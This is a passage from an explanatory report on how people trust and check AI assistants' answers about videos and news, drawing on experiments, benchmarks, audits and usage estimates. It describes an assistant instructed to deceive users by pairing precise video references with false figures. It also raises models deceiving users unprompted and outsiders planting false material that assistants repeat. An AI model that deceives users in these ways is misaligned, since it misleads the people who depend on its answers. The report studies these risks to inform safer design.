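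Users may also like a highlighted answer less. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the United States Google's AI answers to nine questions about public issues, such as vaccines and gun control. In one group, the researchers marked claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and sometimes also marked supported claims in green. This group's average trust was 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale, and people in it were less willing to share the answers.

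Li and Aral's own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colors, and each participant saw the two versions about equally often. If the average fall was 0.16 points, nearly all of it must have come from the version with orange alone. Li and Aral also never tested green alone. Lower trust may be the right response when a claim really is disputed.

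### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources make an AI's answers easier to check and whether explanations expose bad reasoning. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The sources were real and mostly accurate.

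| What appeared with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any support, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. (In fact, about 48% of South Americans live in Brazil.)

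Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

Even so, a designer might reasonably include both sources and an explanation. At the acceptance rates in the table, people given both would get more answers right than people given sources alone if the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. The explanation does harm only when the assistant is wrong, which is rare if the assistant is good. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and a medical service might prefer that people reject more right answers if that stops them from accepting one dangerous wrong one.

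Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved.

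Asking the assistant for more help may not be a good substitute for checking. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions with ChatGPT, then try again with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

### When nobody opens the citation

Sources helped only modestly in the larger experiment, partly because few people used them. Participants opened a source for only 26% of the answers that had one. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 did every time. As in the chatbot study by Yazan and colleagues, some people checked habitually and others didn't check at all.

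People who opened at least one source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who opened none and about 80% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so these differences don't measure the effect of clicking. But 63% is high for people who had just opened mostly accurate pages. Each link led to a whole web page, and they may not have found the relevant sentence.

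A citation can also influence people who never open it, because they may take it as a sign that the answer is well founded. A citation to a source the assistant misread or invented gives them the same impression.

Li and Aral showed some participants AI answers with reference links. The links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and whether all the references were valid made no detectable difference. The test of invalid references was mild, since the researchers replaced only one reference in seven of the nine answers. For the other two questions, Google's original references were already faulty, so both versions contained bad ones. Because the text of each answer stayed the same, the experiment shows that links raised trust but not whether they led people to accept false answers.

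The results from Kim and colleagues help fill that gap. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 and made them rate the answer's justification more highly. But sources also made people accept wrong answers less often. In that experiment, the people who used the sources to catch errors evidently outweighed any who were merely impressed by them.

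The net effect of a citation depends on how many people open it. Suppose a citation lowers acceptance of a false answer by *D* points among people who open it and raises it by *B* points among those who don't. It lowers acceptance overall only if more than *B*/(*B* + *D*) of people open it. If *D* is 45 and *B* is 5 (both invented figures), the threshold is 10%. Acceptance then falls by 8 points if 26% of people open the source, and rises by about 4.5 points if 1% do.

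In everyday search, the share appears to be close to the lower figure. The Pew Research Center analyzed browsing data that 900 US adults had agreed to share. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, the data covered nearly 69,000 searches. People clicked a source link on 1% of visits to search pages with a summary, although the title describes this as 1% of users. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

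The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't isolate the summary's effect, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. An unopened link also isn't always a sign of carelessness, since many searches are about things that hardly matter. But the 1% figure suggests that laboratory experiments overstate how much citations protect people. Participants know that a researcher is watching, and they have often agreed to spend a fixed time on the task. In Kim and colleagues' smaller study, where participants were asked to think aloud over a video call, the rate of opening sources was 64%.

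### Making a video quicker to check

Checking a citation to a video usually takes longer than checking one to a web page, because viewers can't skim a video. An assistant could link to the exact second, show the relevant line of the transcript, or play a short clip beside its answer. The table repeats the earlier estimate of when a five-minute clip is worth checking, this time with these features. It keeps the same assumptions about error rates and the value of people's time, but the checking times for the new features are guesses.

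| What the assistant provides | Time to check | Worth checking if a mistake costs more than | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a five-minute video | 300 seconds | $15 | The viewer skips past the passage |
| Link to the exact second | 15 seconds | 75 cents | The link leads to a related but wrong moment |
| Short clip beside the answer | 15 seconds | 75 cents | The clip leaves out a later correction |
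| Line of the transcript | 5 seconds | 25 cents | The transcript is wrong, or the fact appears only on screen |

None of the experiments above tested these features, so the case for them rests on estimates. In the logs from the video experiment, people opened a long video after 27% of the deceiving assistant's answers about it, but reached the relevant passage after only 20%. A link to the exact second could close most of that gap. Any larger benefit would have to come from the other 73% of answers, after which people never opened the video. An easier check might persuade some of them to look, but the experience with web links suggests that many would ignore it. People wouldn't have to decide to click if a clip were already playing or a transcript line were in plain view.

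An exact reference can also make a false answer more convincing. Møller and colleagues told their deceptive assistant to refer to real moments in the video. It could link to the second when the reporter says 75% of rooms have cameras, and still give the figure as 40%. Playing the link would expose the lie, but a user who saw only the precise reference might find the 40% easier to believe.

Designers can reduce this risk by producing the evidence separately from the answer. An assistant that writes out the supporting quotation itself can alter it to match its mistake, but if the service copies the line directly from the video's captions, the true figure appears next to the false one. The assistant can still pick the wrong passage, such as one about guards instead of cameras. A short excerpt could then seem to confirm the answer unless it includes enough of the surrounding speech.

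A researcher could test these designs by randomly giving people a link to the start of the video, a link to the exact second, a transcript line or a clip, each with both true and false answers. Another group would see a precise time, such as "at 1:04", with no link. If this group accepted more false answers than people who got no reference, the reference alone would be making answers more persuasive. Comparing this group with people who got a working link to the same moment would show how much the ability to check helps.

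### Answering before seeing the answer

An assistant can require people to think before it gives an answer, instead of making a check easier. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in decisions about nutrition and reported in 2021 that they can reduce over-reliance. In one version, people give their own answer first, so they have something to compare with the assistant's.

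Answering before seeing the assistant's answer offers little protection to people who are only guessing. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people answered alone first, but about 90% of those with little confidence and no feedback switched to the advisor's answer. A user who has to guess the share of Louvre rooms with cameras may type 60% and then accept the assistant's 40% without checking it. Requiring people to answer first makes more sense for a puzzle or a calculation, where they can reach a sound answer on their own.

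For a question about a video, it would be more useful to make people watch the passage first. If the passage lasts 15 seconds and one answer in ten is wrong, users watch two and a half minutes of video for each error they could catch. That is far less than watching the whole clip every time, but the assistant may pick the wrong passage.

People are also likely to find such steps annoying. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, participants rated their search experience 4.4 out of 5 on average with the AI tool and 3.1 with the slower search engine, although some of the AI tool's users had just made a wrong choice because of it. In the second experiment, highlighting also scored slightly below plain text (3.7 to 3.9, against 4.2), though this may be chance. A company that forced every user to watch a passage could lose users to a competitor that didn't, and those who stayed might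 let the clip play without listening. It could limit the requirement to questions where an error would be serious, such as the dose of a medicine in an instructional video, and provide only a link for questions like the one about the museum's cameras.

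## How often deployed assistants get video and other media wrong

The estimates of when checking is worthwhile assumed that an assistant is wrong one time in ten. The helpful assistant in the video experiment came close to that rate. The table gives the share of its responses that were right, as Møller and colleagues report it. The data include the first two rounds of the groups that later faced the deceiving assistant.

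| Round | Long videos, always helpful | Long videos, later deceiving | Short videos, always helpful | Short videos, later deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2% | 90.2% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 88.9% | – | 91.2% | – |

Averaging the columns gives an error rate of about 9.5% for long videos and 5.5% for short ones. The individual figures in the table are less precise than that. In the first round, accuracy differed by 6 points between two groups that had the same assistant and the same long videos, presumably because of chance and what people asked.

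The grading could hide some errors. Refusals and vague replies counted as right, as they did for the deceiving assistant, and the graders couldn't catch invented details that their list of facts didn't cover. They may also have marked a few true replies wrong. For example, one listed answer places the robbery on the Louvre's first floor, which Americans would call the second.

### From a video to an answer

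An assistant typically works from still images, called frames, taken from the video at intervals. The system may also add the title, description, captions and sound, with the sound supplied as a transcript or in a form the model can process directly. The model then generates an answer from this material, and each step can introduce errors.

A model that sees only some of a video's frames can miss a detail that appears briefly. *DataVista* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 961 YouTube videos that present data in charts. In the main test, each model received 50 evenly spaced frames per video, or one every 18 seconds for a 15-minute video. One question asked how many basketball shots were made in total across two shooting styles. The results appeared on screen between two of the sampled frames, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered incorrectly. When it had the complete video with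 sound, it read the figures 18 and 14 and correctly answered 32.

Other details come only from the narration. One question about rainfall depended on a 50% increase that wasn't visible in any frame, so Gemini 3.1 Pro needed the subtitles to calculate the answer. If automatic captioning had turned "fifty" into "fifteen", the answer would have been wrong. This risk is common, since 535 of the videos had only automatically generated English captions. A transcript can also leave out sounds such as a siren or a slammed door. *VideoOdyssey* (2026) illustrates five types of error with Gemini 2.5 Pro, including errors about non-verbal sound.

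The model may also misread text that it does receive. For one DataVista video, it gave the Nintendo Wii's three-year sales as 45 million, when the chart showed about 20 million. And it may repeat a claim in a video's title even if the video doesn't support it.

Finally, the model has to select the right facts and connect them correctly. One question was how much a value had risen between a low in January 2026 and a peak in February. The correct answer was about 88%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 111.91%, the full-year increase printed on the chart. A viewer who checked this answer might see that figure on the screen and wrongly take it as confirmation.

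Xie and colleagues examined 120 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors from the 50-frame test. They attributed 47.5% to misperceiving the charts, 42.5% to faulty reasoning and 10% to misunderstanding the question. The perception errors occurred even though the model had the relevant frames, so giving it more frames wouldn't necessarily prevent them. Giving the model complete videos with sound raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 73.5%.

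### Error rates in tests from 2026

Researchers usually measure these errors with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *OmniCompass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on videos of sport, traffic, films, news and other subjects, using questions with five possible answers. *OmniHalluc-L* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of claims about long videos. One claim in each pair was true, and the other connected real material from the video wrongly, for example by attributing a remark to the wrong speaker. Models saw one claim at a time and earned credit only if they judged both claims in a pair correctly.

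| Test | Videos | Model | Score | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, with sound | 28 seconds to 15 minutes | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.9% | 20.8% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 20.8% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, without sound | 30 seconds to 88 minutes | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.3% | 20% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 20% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, with sound | 240 of the same videos, different questions | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.3% | 20% |
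| Dong and colleagues, with sound | 24 minutes on average | Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% of pairs | 25% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% of pairs | 25% |

Gemini 3 Flash's error rate depends heavily on the questions. In the video experiment, 5% to 10% of its responses were wrong, but it got 31% of the DataVista questions wrong. Even on those that only required reading data from a chart, it was wrong about 20% of the time. In the test with paired claims, it failed on 32.2% of pairs. Each failed pair contains one or two mistakes, so it misjudged between 16% and 32% of the individual claims.

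The higher error rates are partly due to how researchers choose questions. Xie and colleagues removed some easy questions by dropping those that Gemini 3 Flash could answer without seeing the video. Some of the remaining questions had several correct options, and a model got credit only if it chose exactly those. Even careful viewers of the same videos made mistakes, scoring 91.7%. But a model answering a multiple-choice question sees the correct answer among the options, unlike an assistant replying to an open question.

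Someone asking about a person's name in a short news clip should therefore expect fewer errors than someone asking which figures in a documentary support its argument. At an error rate of 10%, watching a five-minute clip to check the answer is worthwhile if a mistake would cost at least about $15. At 31%, that threshold falls to about $5.

Rephrasing a question can also change whether the answer is right. Liu, Wang and colleagues asked each question twice, once in words alone and once with an image replacing part of the description. The ten models they compared most closely answered 10.5% to 25.1% of questions correctly in only one version. A user who asks twice and gets different answers has a reason to check, but a model can also repeat its mistake, so matching answers don't prove it is right.

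### Finding the right moment

An assistant that links to the exact second of a video has to find that second, and models are worse at this than at answering questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues asked models for the start and end of an event, then scored each answer by dividing the time it shared with the true interval by the total time the two covered. With sound, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored at least 50% on 46.9% of events described in words.

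This standard is stricter than a link requires. Suppose the right passage runs from 1:00 to 1:07 and the assistant gives 1:04 to 1:11. The two intervals share three of the 11 seconds they cover together, a match of 27%, but a viewer who follows the link still lands inside the passage. The speaker may already have said the relevant words by then, so a service could start playback a few seconds early.

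Labeling each frame with its time raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score for locating events in videos without sound by 18 points. The score required the model to be accurate and consistent across both versions of a question. A company could add such labels without any extra work from users.

### Do longer videos cause more errors?

Several tests found that AI models get video wrong, and more often when the video is longer or the evidence is older. In *Video-HolmesV2* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 82.8% on videos of 10 to 20 minutes and 66.5% on films of 60 to 150 minutes. *S-EMBER* (2026) tested models on continuous footage filmed from a person's point of view. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 50.3% of questions correctly when the evidence was up to 30 seconds old, and 29.2% when it was more than eight minutes old. People scored between 88% and 93% whatever the delay, which suggests that the questions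 about older events weren't simply harder.

Brief events are especially easy to miss in long videos. In *Moment-Video* (2026), the same model's accuracy was 40.8% on clips of five to ten seconds, 29.0% on clips of 20 to 60 seconds and 4.8% on clips of three minutes or more. The last figure is unreliable because the group was small, and 4.8% would fit one right answer out of 21.

For ordinary questions about videos of up to 15 minutes, length seems to matter less. Given frames and subtitles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.4% on DataVista videos of up to three minutes, 73.7% on those of six to nine minutes and 67.0% on longer ones. With frames alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 was 8.9 points less accurate on the longest videos than on the shortest. Adding subtitles reduced the gap to 1.4 points, probably because they contained facts that the frames missed.

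Liu, Wang and colleagues compared ten models on short and long videos. All ten did worse at locating events as length increased, but only six did worse at answering questions. The long videos also differed in content, so length may not have caused the declines. Frame sampling further complicates the comparison, because 64 frames spread over an 88-minute video are about 83 seconds apart, and a model may miss an event between frames however well it handles long videos.

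Dividing a video into shorter segments may help. In a competition described in *Perception Test 2025* (2026), the two leading teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe short segments of videos lasting an hour or more, then reasoned from the descriptions. The better system answered 78.0% of questions correctly, compared with 99.6% for people. The test had only 59 questions, so the system's score has a margin of error of about 11 points.

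### Answers about the news

The benchmark tests used models directly, whereas the public usually uses them through finished products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked these assistants 30 common questions about the news in 14 languages in May and June 2025. They then evaluated 2,709 answers.

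The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included links to pages that didn't support a claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

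The type of question made a large difference here, too. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found a significant problem in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, a fixed number, but in 47% of those about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar, which changed as the news developed.

One Gemini answer combined several errors in its use of a broadcast. Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and Gemini based part of its answer on a satirical radio segment, which it misquoted and treated as factual reporting. It linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information, so a user who opened the link would have found the answer unsupported but might not have learned that the original was satire.

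The audit probably gives a better picture of sourcing problems than of error rates in everyday use. The journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organizations where possible, which may have led to unsupported attributions when the assistants couldn't find any. Broadcasters also have an interest in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, but their journalists were well placed to recognize distortions of their own reporting.

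Assistants appeared to be improving. In the BBC's part of the audit, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in its earlier study. Assistants also refused a smaller share of questions, 0.5% in the full audit compared with 3% in the earlier BBC study. The companies have released newer models since the audit, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current performance.

### A public mistake in a video summary

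Large platforms have been adding AI systems that answer questions or summarize media. Møller and colleagues cite Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and the AI summaries in major search engines. AI-generated video summaries went wrong at Amazon's Prime Video, which began testing recaps in the United States in November 2025. The recaps combined clips from a series with an AI-generated voice-over.

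The recap of the first season of the science-fiction series *Fallout* placed one character's flashback in "1950s America", but the scene takes place in 2077, as FlowingData's *AI generated recaps pulled by Amazon Prime Video* (2025) notes. The series gives that period a 1950s look, so a system that relied heavily on the images could easily make this mistake. Fans also found that the recap misdescribed a scene between two main characters, according to Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025).

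Amazon removed the recap in December 2025, shortly before the second season began. Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout* reports that recaps had also disappeared from the web pages of the other four series in the test. Fans could catch the errors because they knew the story. Their complaints also help people who need a recap and are less likely to notice errors, because everyone sees the same video. When a chatbot answers one person, the public doesn't see the answer and so can't review it.

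### Four sources of false answers

An assistant can give a false or misleading answer through ordinary error, such as misreading a chart, or because a person or the model itself has interfered with the process. The best way to check the answer depends on the cause.

| Cause | What happens | Would opening the source help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The system misses, misreads or confuses something | Usually, if the person finds the right passage |
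| Planted material | An outsider adds material intended to mislead the system | Not always, because the source may contain the false material |
| Operator's slant | The company running the service favors certain sources or views | Only partly, because accurate statements can still leave out important facts |
| Deception by the model | The model misleads users without an instruction to do so | Usually, if the source is sound |

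The benchmark tests and the news audit mainly measure ordinary errors, so they can't show how often deliberate attempts to mislead a system would succeed. An attacker could concentrate on one subject, so a service might have a low average error rate and still be unreliable about that subject. To detect planted material, a user may need an independent source, such as another broadcaster's report of the same event.

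Slant is harder to measure because an answer can be one-sided without containing a false statement. Møller and colleagues cite an audit by Minici and colleagues, who found that AI systems drew on a narrower range of news outlets and that different models favored different ones. Such patterns can arise from training or search methods, so they don't prove that a company intended them. A researcher could look for slant by asking several services the same questions and comparing which outlets and viewpoints each one leaves out.

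The researchers controlled the deceiving assistant's instructions in the video experiment, so it most closely resembles a service whose operator has told it to mislead. But participants saw only its answers, and would have had the same reason to believe them if an outsider had planted the false information. The results are therefore relevant to other causes of false answers, as long as the answers are equally plausible and the source is just as easy to check.

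The benchmark tests and the news audit cannot show how often a model deceives users without being instructed to, because a false answer looks the same whether the model was mistaken or deceptive.

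## Estimating the effect across many users

Multiplying three quantities gives a rough estimate of how many false answers people receive and don't check:

unchecked false answers = *Q* × *e* × *u*

*Q* is the number of questions people ask an assistant, *e* is the share it answers wrongly, and *u* is the share of those wrong answers that people don't check. The table applies the formula to one million questions about videos, with *u* at 70%.

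| Error rate | False answers | Unchecked false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 21,000 |
| 8% | 80,000 | 56,000 |
| 16% | 160,000 | 112,000 |

Both rates come from the video experiment by Møller and colleagues. The helpful assistant's error rate averaged about 7.5%, ranging from about 3% to 16% across groups and rounds. The 70% comes from the deceiving round, where people who asked the assistant first did not open the video after 411 of its 576 answers (71%).

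Some people reject a false answer without opening anything to check it, so not every unchecked answer is believed, but few did this in that experiment.

### What would move the estimate

The error rate affects the estimate most because it varies so much with the type of question. The model behind the assistant got 31% of one set of harder questions wrong, mostly questions about charts. At that rate, the estimate would be 217,000.

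The share of answers left unchecked varies less. An occasional honest mistake may arouse less suspicion than a series of lies. In the third round, people who asked the helpful assistant first didn't open the video after 83% of its answers, most of which were true. At that rate, an assistant with an 8% error rate would leave about 66,000 false answers unchecked per million answers.

The 71% also leaves out people who opened the video before asking. If they are included, people answered without opening the video in 62% of the cases where they used the deceiving assistant, which gives about 50,000. On the web, where people seldom click the sources of an AI summary, the number could approach the full 80,000.

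The calculation depends on the share of answers left unchecked, which can differ greatly from the share of people who don't check. Suppose half of a service's users ask one question a week and always check the answer, while the other half ask nine and never check. Then 90% of answers go unchecked, even though only half the users fail to check. Everyone in the video experiment had nine questions, so the experiment can't show whether heavy users check less.

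### Estimates for whole services

Journalists have already published such an estimate for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The *New York Times* asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test them on 4,326 searches. The resulting article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reports that 91% of the answers were right in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article estimates that there are tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

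The estimate appears to assume that every search produces an AI answer, since 9% of 5 trillion searches a year is 450 billion, or about 51 million an hour. In the browsing data behind *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), collected in 2025, only about 18% of searches produced one. That would reduce the estimate to about 9 million an hour.

The error rate is also uncertain. Google objected that the test questions contain mistakes and don't resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the test consists of questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes errors more likely.

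Checking the linked pages may not help much either. Answers were more accurate in February than in October, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

The number of AI answers depends on Google as well as its users. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025. The share of US searches that returned an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%, and the number of countries with AI answers rose from seven to 229. Since the searches were identical, the increase must have come from Google's policies or technology.

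These shares are much higher than 18%, probably because the test searches included many full questions. Questions returned AI answers 60% of the time across all countries in 2025, compared with 12% for searches for a particular website. The companies' choices can also affect whether users check answers. Google showed references with only 50% of its AI answers about Covid, compared with 92% of those on other subjects.

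Chatbots add to the total. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), cited by Møller and colleagues, classified 24.4% of ChatGPT use as information seeking. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the share had been 14% a year earlier, and users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. In data from 2026, OpenAI still lists information seeking among the leading uses. It puts multimedia use at 7.8% of messages, but that includes making images, so we can't tell from it how many people ask about videos.

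A quarter of 2.5 billion messages is roughly 600 million a day. Applying the 8% and 70% from the video experiment would give about 34 million unchecked false answers a day, but there is no good reason to expect error and checking rates for questions about news clips to hold for questions about recipes or tax rules.

Aral and colleagues want the companies to report, for each market and topic, how often AI answers appear, how often people click the cited sources, and how often the answers are wrong. Researchers could then estimate the effect separately for each topic instead of borrowing rates from an experiment.

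### Compared with what?

A count of false answers doesn't show whether an assistant leaves people worse informed, because they also make mistakes without one. The long-video results allow a rough comparison. Let *a* be people's accuracy when the assistant is right and *b* their accuracy when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *b*

If *a* and *b* don't change with the error rate, accuracy falls in a straight line as errors increase. In the experiment, people who didn't watch were 85% accurate with an assistant that was wrong about 9.5% of the time, and 17% accurate with one that was wrong about 90% of the time. The line through these two points implies that *a* is about 93% and *b* about 9%.

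The next table compares the line with people's accuracy without an assistant, which was about 50% when they didn't watch the video and 86% when they did.

| Assistant's error rate | Accuracy without watching | Change for people who wouldn't have watched | Change for people who would have watched but stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | +41 points | +4 points |
| 8% | 86% | +37 points | 0 |
| 16% | 80% | +30 points | −7 points |
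| 31% | 67% | +17 points | −19 points |
| 50% | 51% | +1 point | −35 points |

People who wouldn't have watched the video benefit from any assistant that is wrong less than about half the time. People who stop watching because they have an assistant lose accuracy once it is wrong more than about 8% of the time. If they keep watching and also use the assistant, they can become more accurate. Participants who watched long videos and had the helpful assistant were 93% accurate.

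The overall effect depends on how many people stop watching the relevant passage. In the third round, people without an assistant watched it for 70% of long-video answers, and people with the helpful assistant watched it for 30%. Out of 100 questions, people would have skipped the passage for about 30 anyway, and the assistant led them to skip it for another 40. Without an assistant, they would have answered about 71% of these 70 questions correctly. The line reaches 71% when the assistant is wrong about 27% of the time.

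With an assistant whose error rate is 8%, people would get about 110,000 more of every million of these questions right than they would without it, even though tens of thousands of its false answers would go unchecked. At 31%, they would get about 26,000 fewer right.

These results depend on a straight line through only two points. If people notice that an assistant is often wrong and start to check or ignore it, their accuracy will be higher than the line predicts. Participants also chose whether to watch, so those who skipped the video when they had an assistant might have scored 60% without one, instead of the 50% that unaided non-watchers scored. If so, the assistant would stop helping them at an error rate of about 39%.

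Accuracy also drops by the same amount whether a wrong answer is a hesitant guess or a confident belief, although people are more likely to repeat a confident belief as fact.

Outside the laboratory, assistants do lead people to skip sources. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized field experiment on this. According to PPC Land, the experiment covered 1,065 desktop users, whose clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared. Their search experience did not improve. The experiment does not show whether people who skipped pages ended up with worse answers.

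### Do people learn less from chatbots than from search?

Research on political questions suggests that people learn about as much from ordinary chatbots as from web search. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to use a search engine or one of three chatbots. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Before and afterwards, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale.

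Researching the statements made people believe true ones more and false ones less, and the effect was nearly the same with either tool. Chatbot users finished sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes, compared with 19.8 for users of the other tool.

The experiment doesn't prove that chatbots and search are equally good. Doing research improved participants' ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 on the researchers' scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could still be worse than search by about a third of the benefit of research. Luettgau and colleagues point out that this range encloses the whole band of differences they had defined as negligible, whereas it would have to lie inside that band to show that the difference was negligible.

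In a second study, with 1,711 people, GPT-4o was instructed either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction noticeably changed what people learned. This result is compatible with the video experiment, because a model can argue for one side using true statements, while the deceiving video assistant was instructed to make false ones.

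Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found a similar result in two nationally representative US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with ChatGPT than with no help, and about as much as with Google.

These findings fit the low-error end of the line, where people who rely on an assistant do about as well as people who consult the source. They provide little evidence about assistants that are often wrong. Luettgau and colleagues also note that they tested people in one country, in short sessions, using models without web search, so the results may not hold for today's search-based assistants.

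### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, each using a different source that is wrong 8% of the time. If the sources err independently, about 80 people get a false answer, and the rest can correct them. If everyone uses one assistant that always gives the same reply, there is a 92% chance that nobody gets a false answer and an 8% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of false answers is 80 in both cases, but when the single assistant is wrong, there may be nobody left to notice the mistake.

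Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. Google's AI Overviews can answer a query correctly and then get it wrong seconds later, according to the *Times* article. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category they examined. That makes shared errors more plausible but doesn't show that they occur, because correct answers to the same question also resemble each other.

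Shared errors make checking one assistant against another less useful. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams were much more likely to give up a correct answer when several AI systems agreed on a wrong one. But a company that discovers a shared error can fix it for everyone at once.

An auditor also has to consider how often people ask each question. An assistant could answer 99 out of 100 test questions correctly and still mislead half its users, if half of them ask the one it gets wrong. This could easily happen with breaking news. The *Times* article describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, although a news story about it appeared directly below. Many people could have asked the same question that week.

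### Effects that build up over time

A single estimate also assumes that people's behavior stays the same, but in the video experiment people relied on the assistant more as the session went on. In the groups that always had the helpful assistant, people asked it without opening the video for 29% of answers in the first round and 50% in the third. At a constant error rate, this increase would raise the number of unchecked false answers by about 70%. A session of about 20 minutes can't show whether reliance would keep growing for months, and tiredness may have contributed to the increase.

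Users often don't find out that an answer was wrong, so these errors may not make them more careful. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on a bad advisor only if they saw the correct answers. A company that judged its error rate by complaints would miss the errors users never noticed.

People can also repost false answers on web pages that assistants later use as sources. A single blog post can be enough to influence an assistant. In a test described in the *Times* article, Thomas Germain, a journalist who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later, Google's AI answer listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his victory.

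Germain wrote the falsehood himself, but an assistant could pick up a reposted AI error in the same way. If each false answer, including those that came from reposts, led to an average of *r* more through reposting, the total would be 1/(1 − *r*) times the original number, as long as *r* was below 1. With *r* at 0.1, the 56,000 unchecked false answers would become about 62,000. The real value of *r* is unknown. Reposting also makes checking less reliable, because someone who looks for a second source may find a copy of the same error.

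### Does using an assistant weaken unaided judgment?

People may become worse at judging information if they regularly leave it to an assistant. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied this in 67 people over four weeks. At the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot, judged them again, and judged new items alone.

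The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points during the sessions. But when participants judged new items just after using it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, about a quarter of the participants felt they were improving.

The evidence for a lasting loss is weaker. When participants judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues therefore suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence contributed to the larger fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom with the task could also have contributed.

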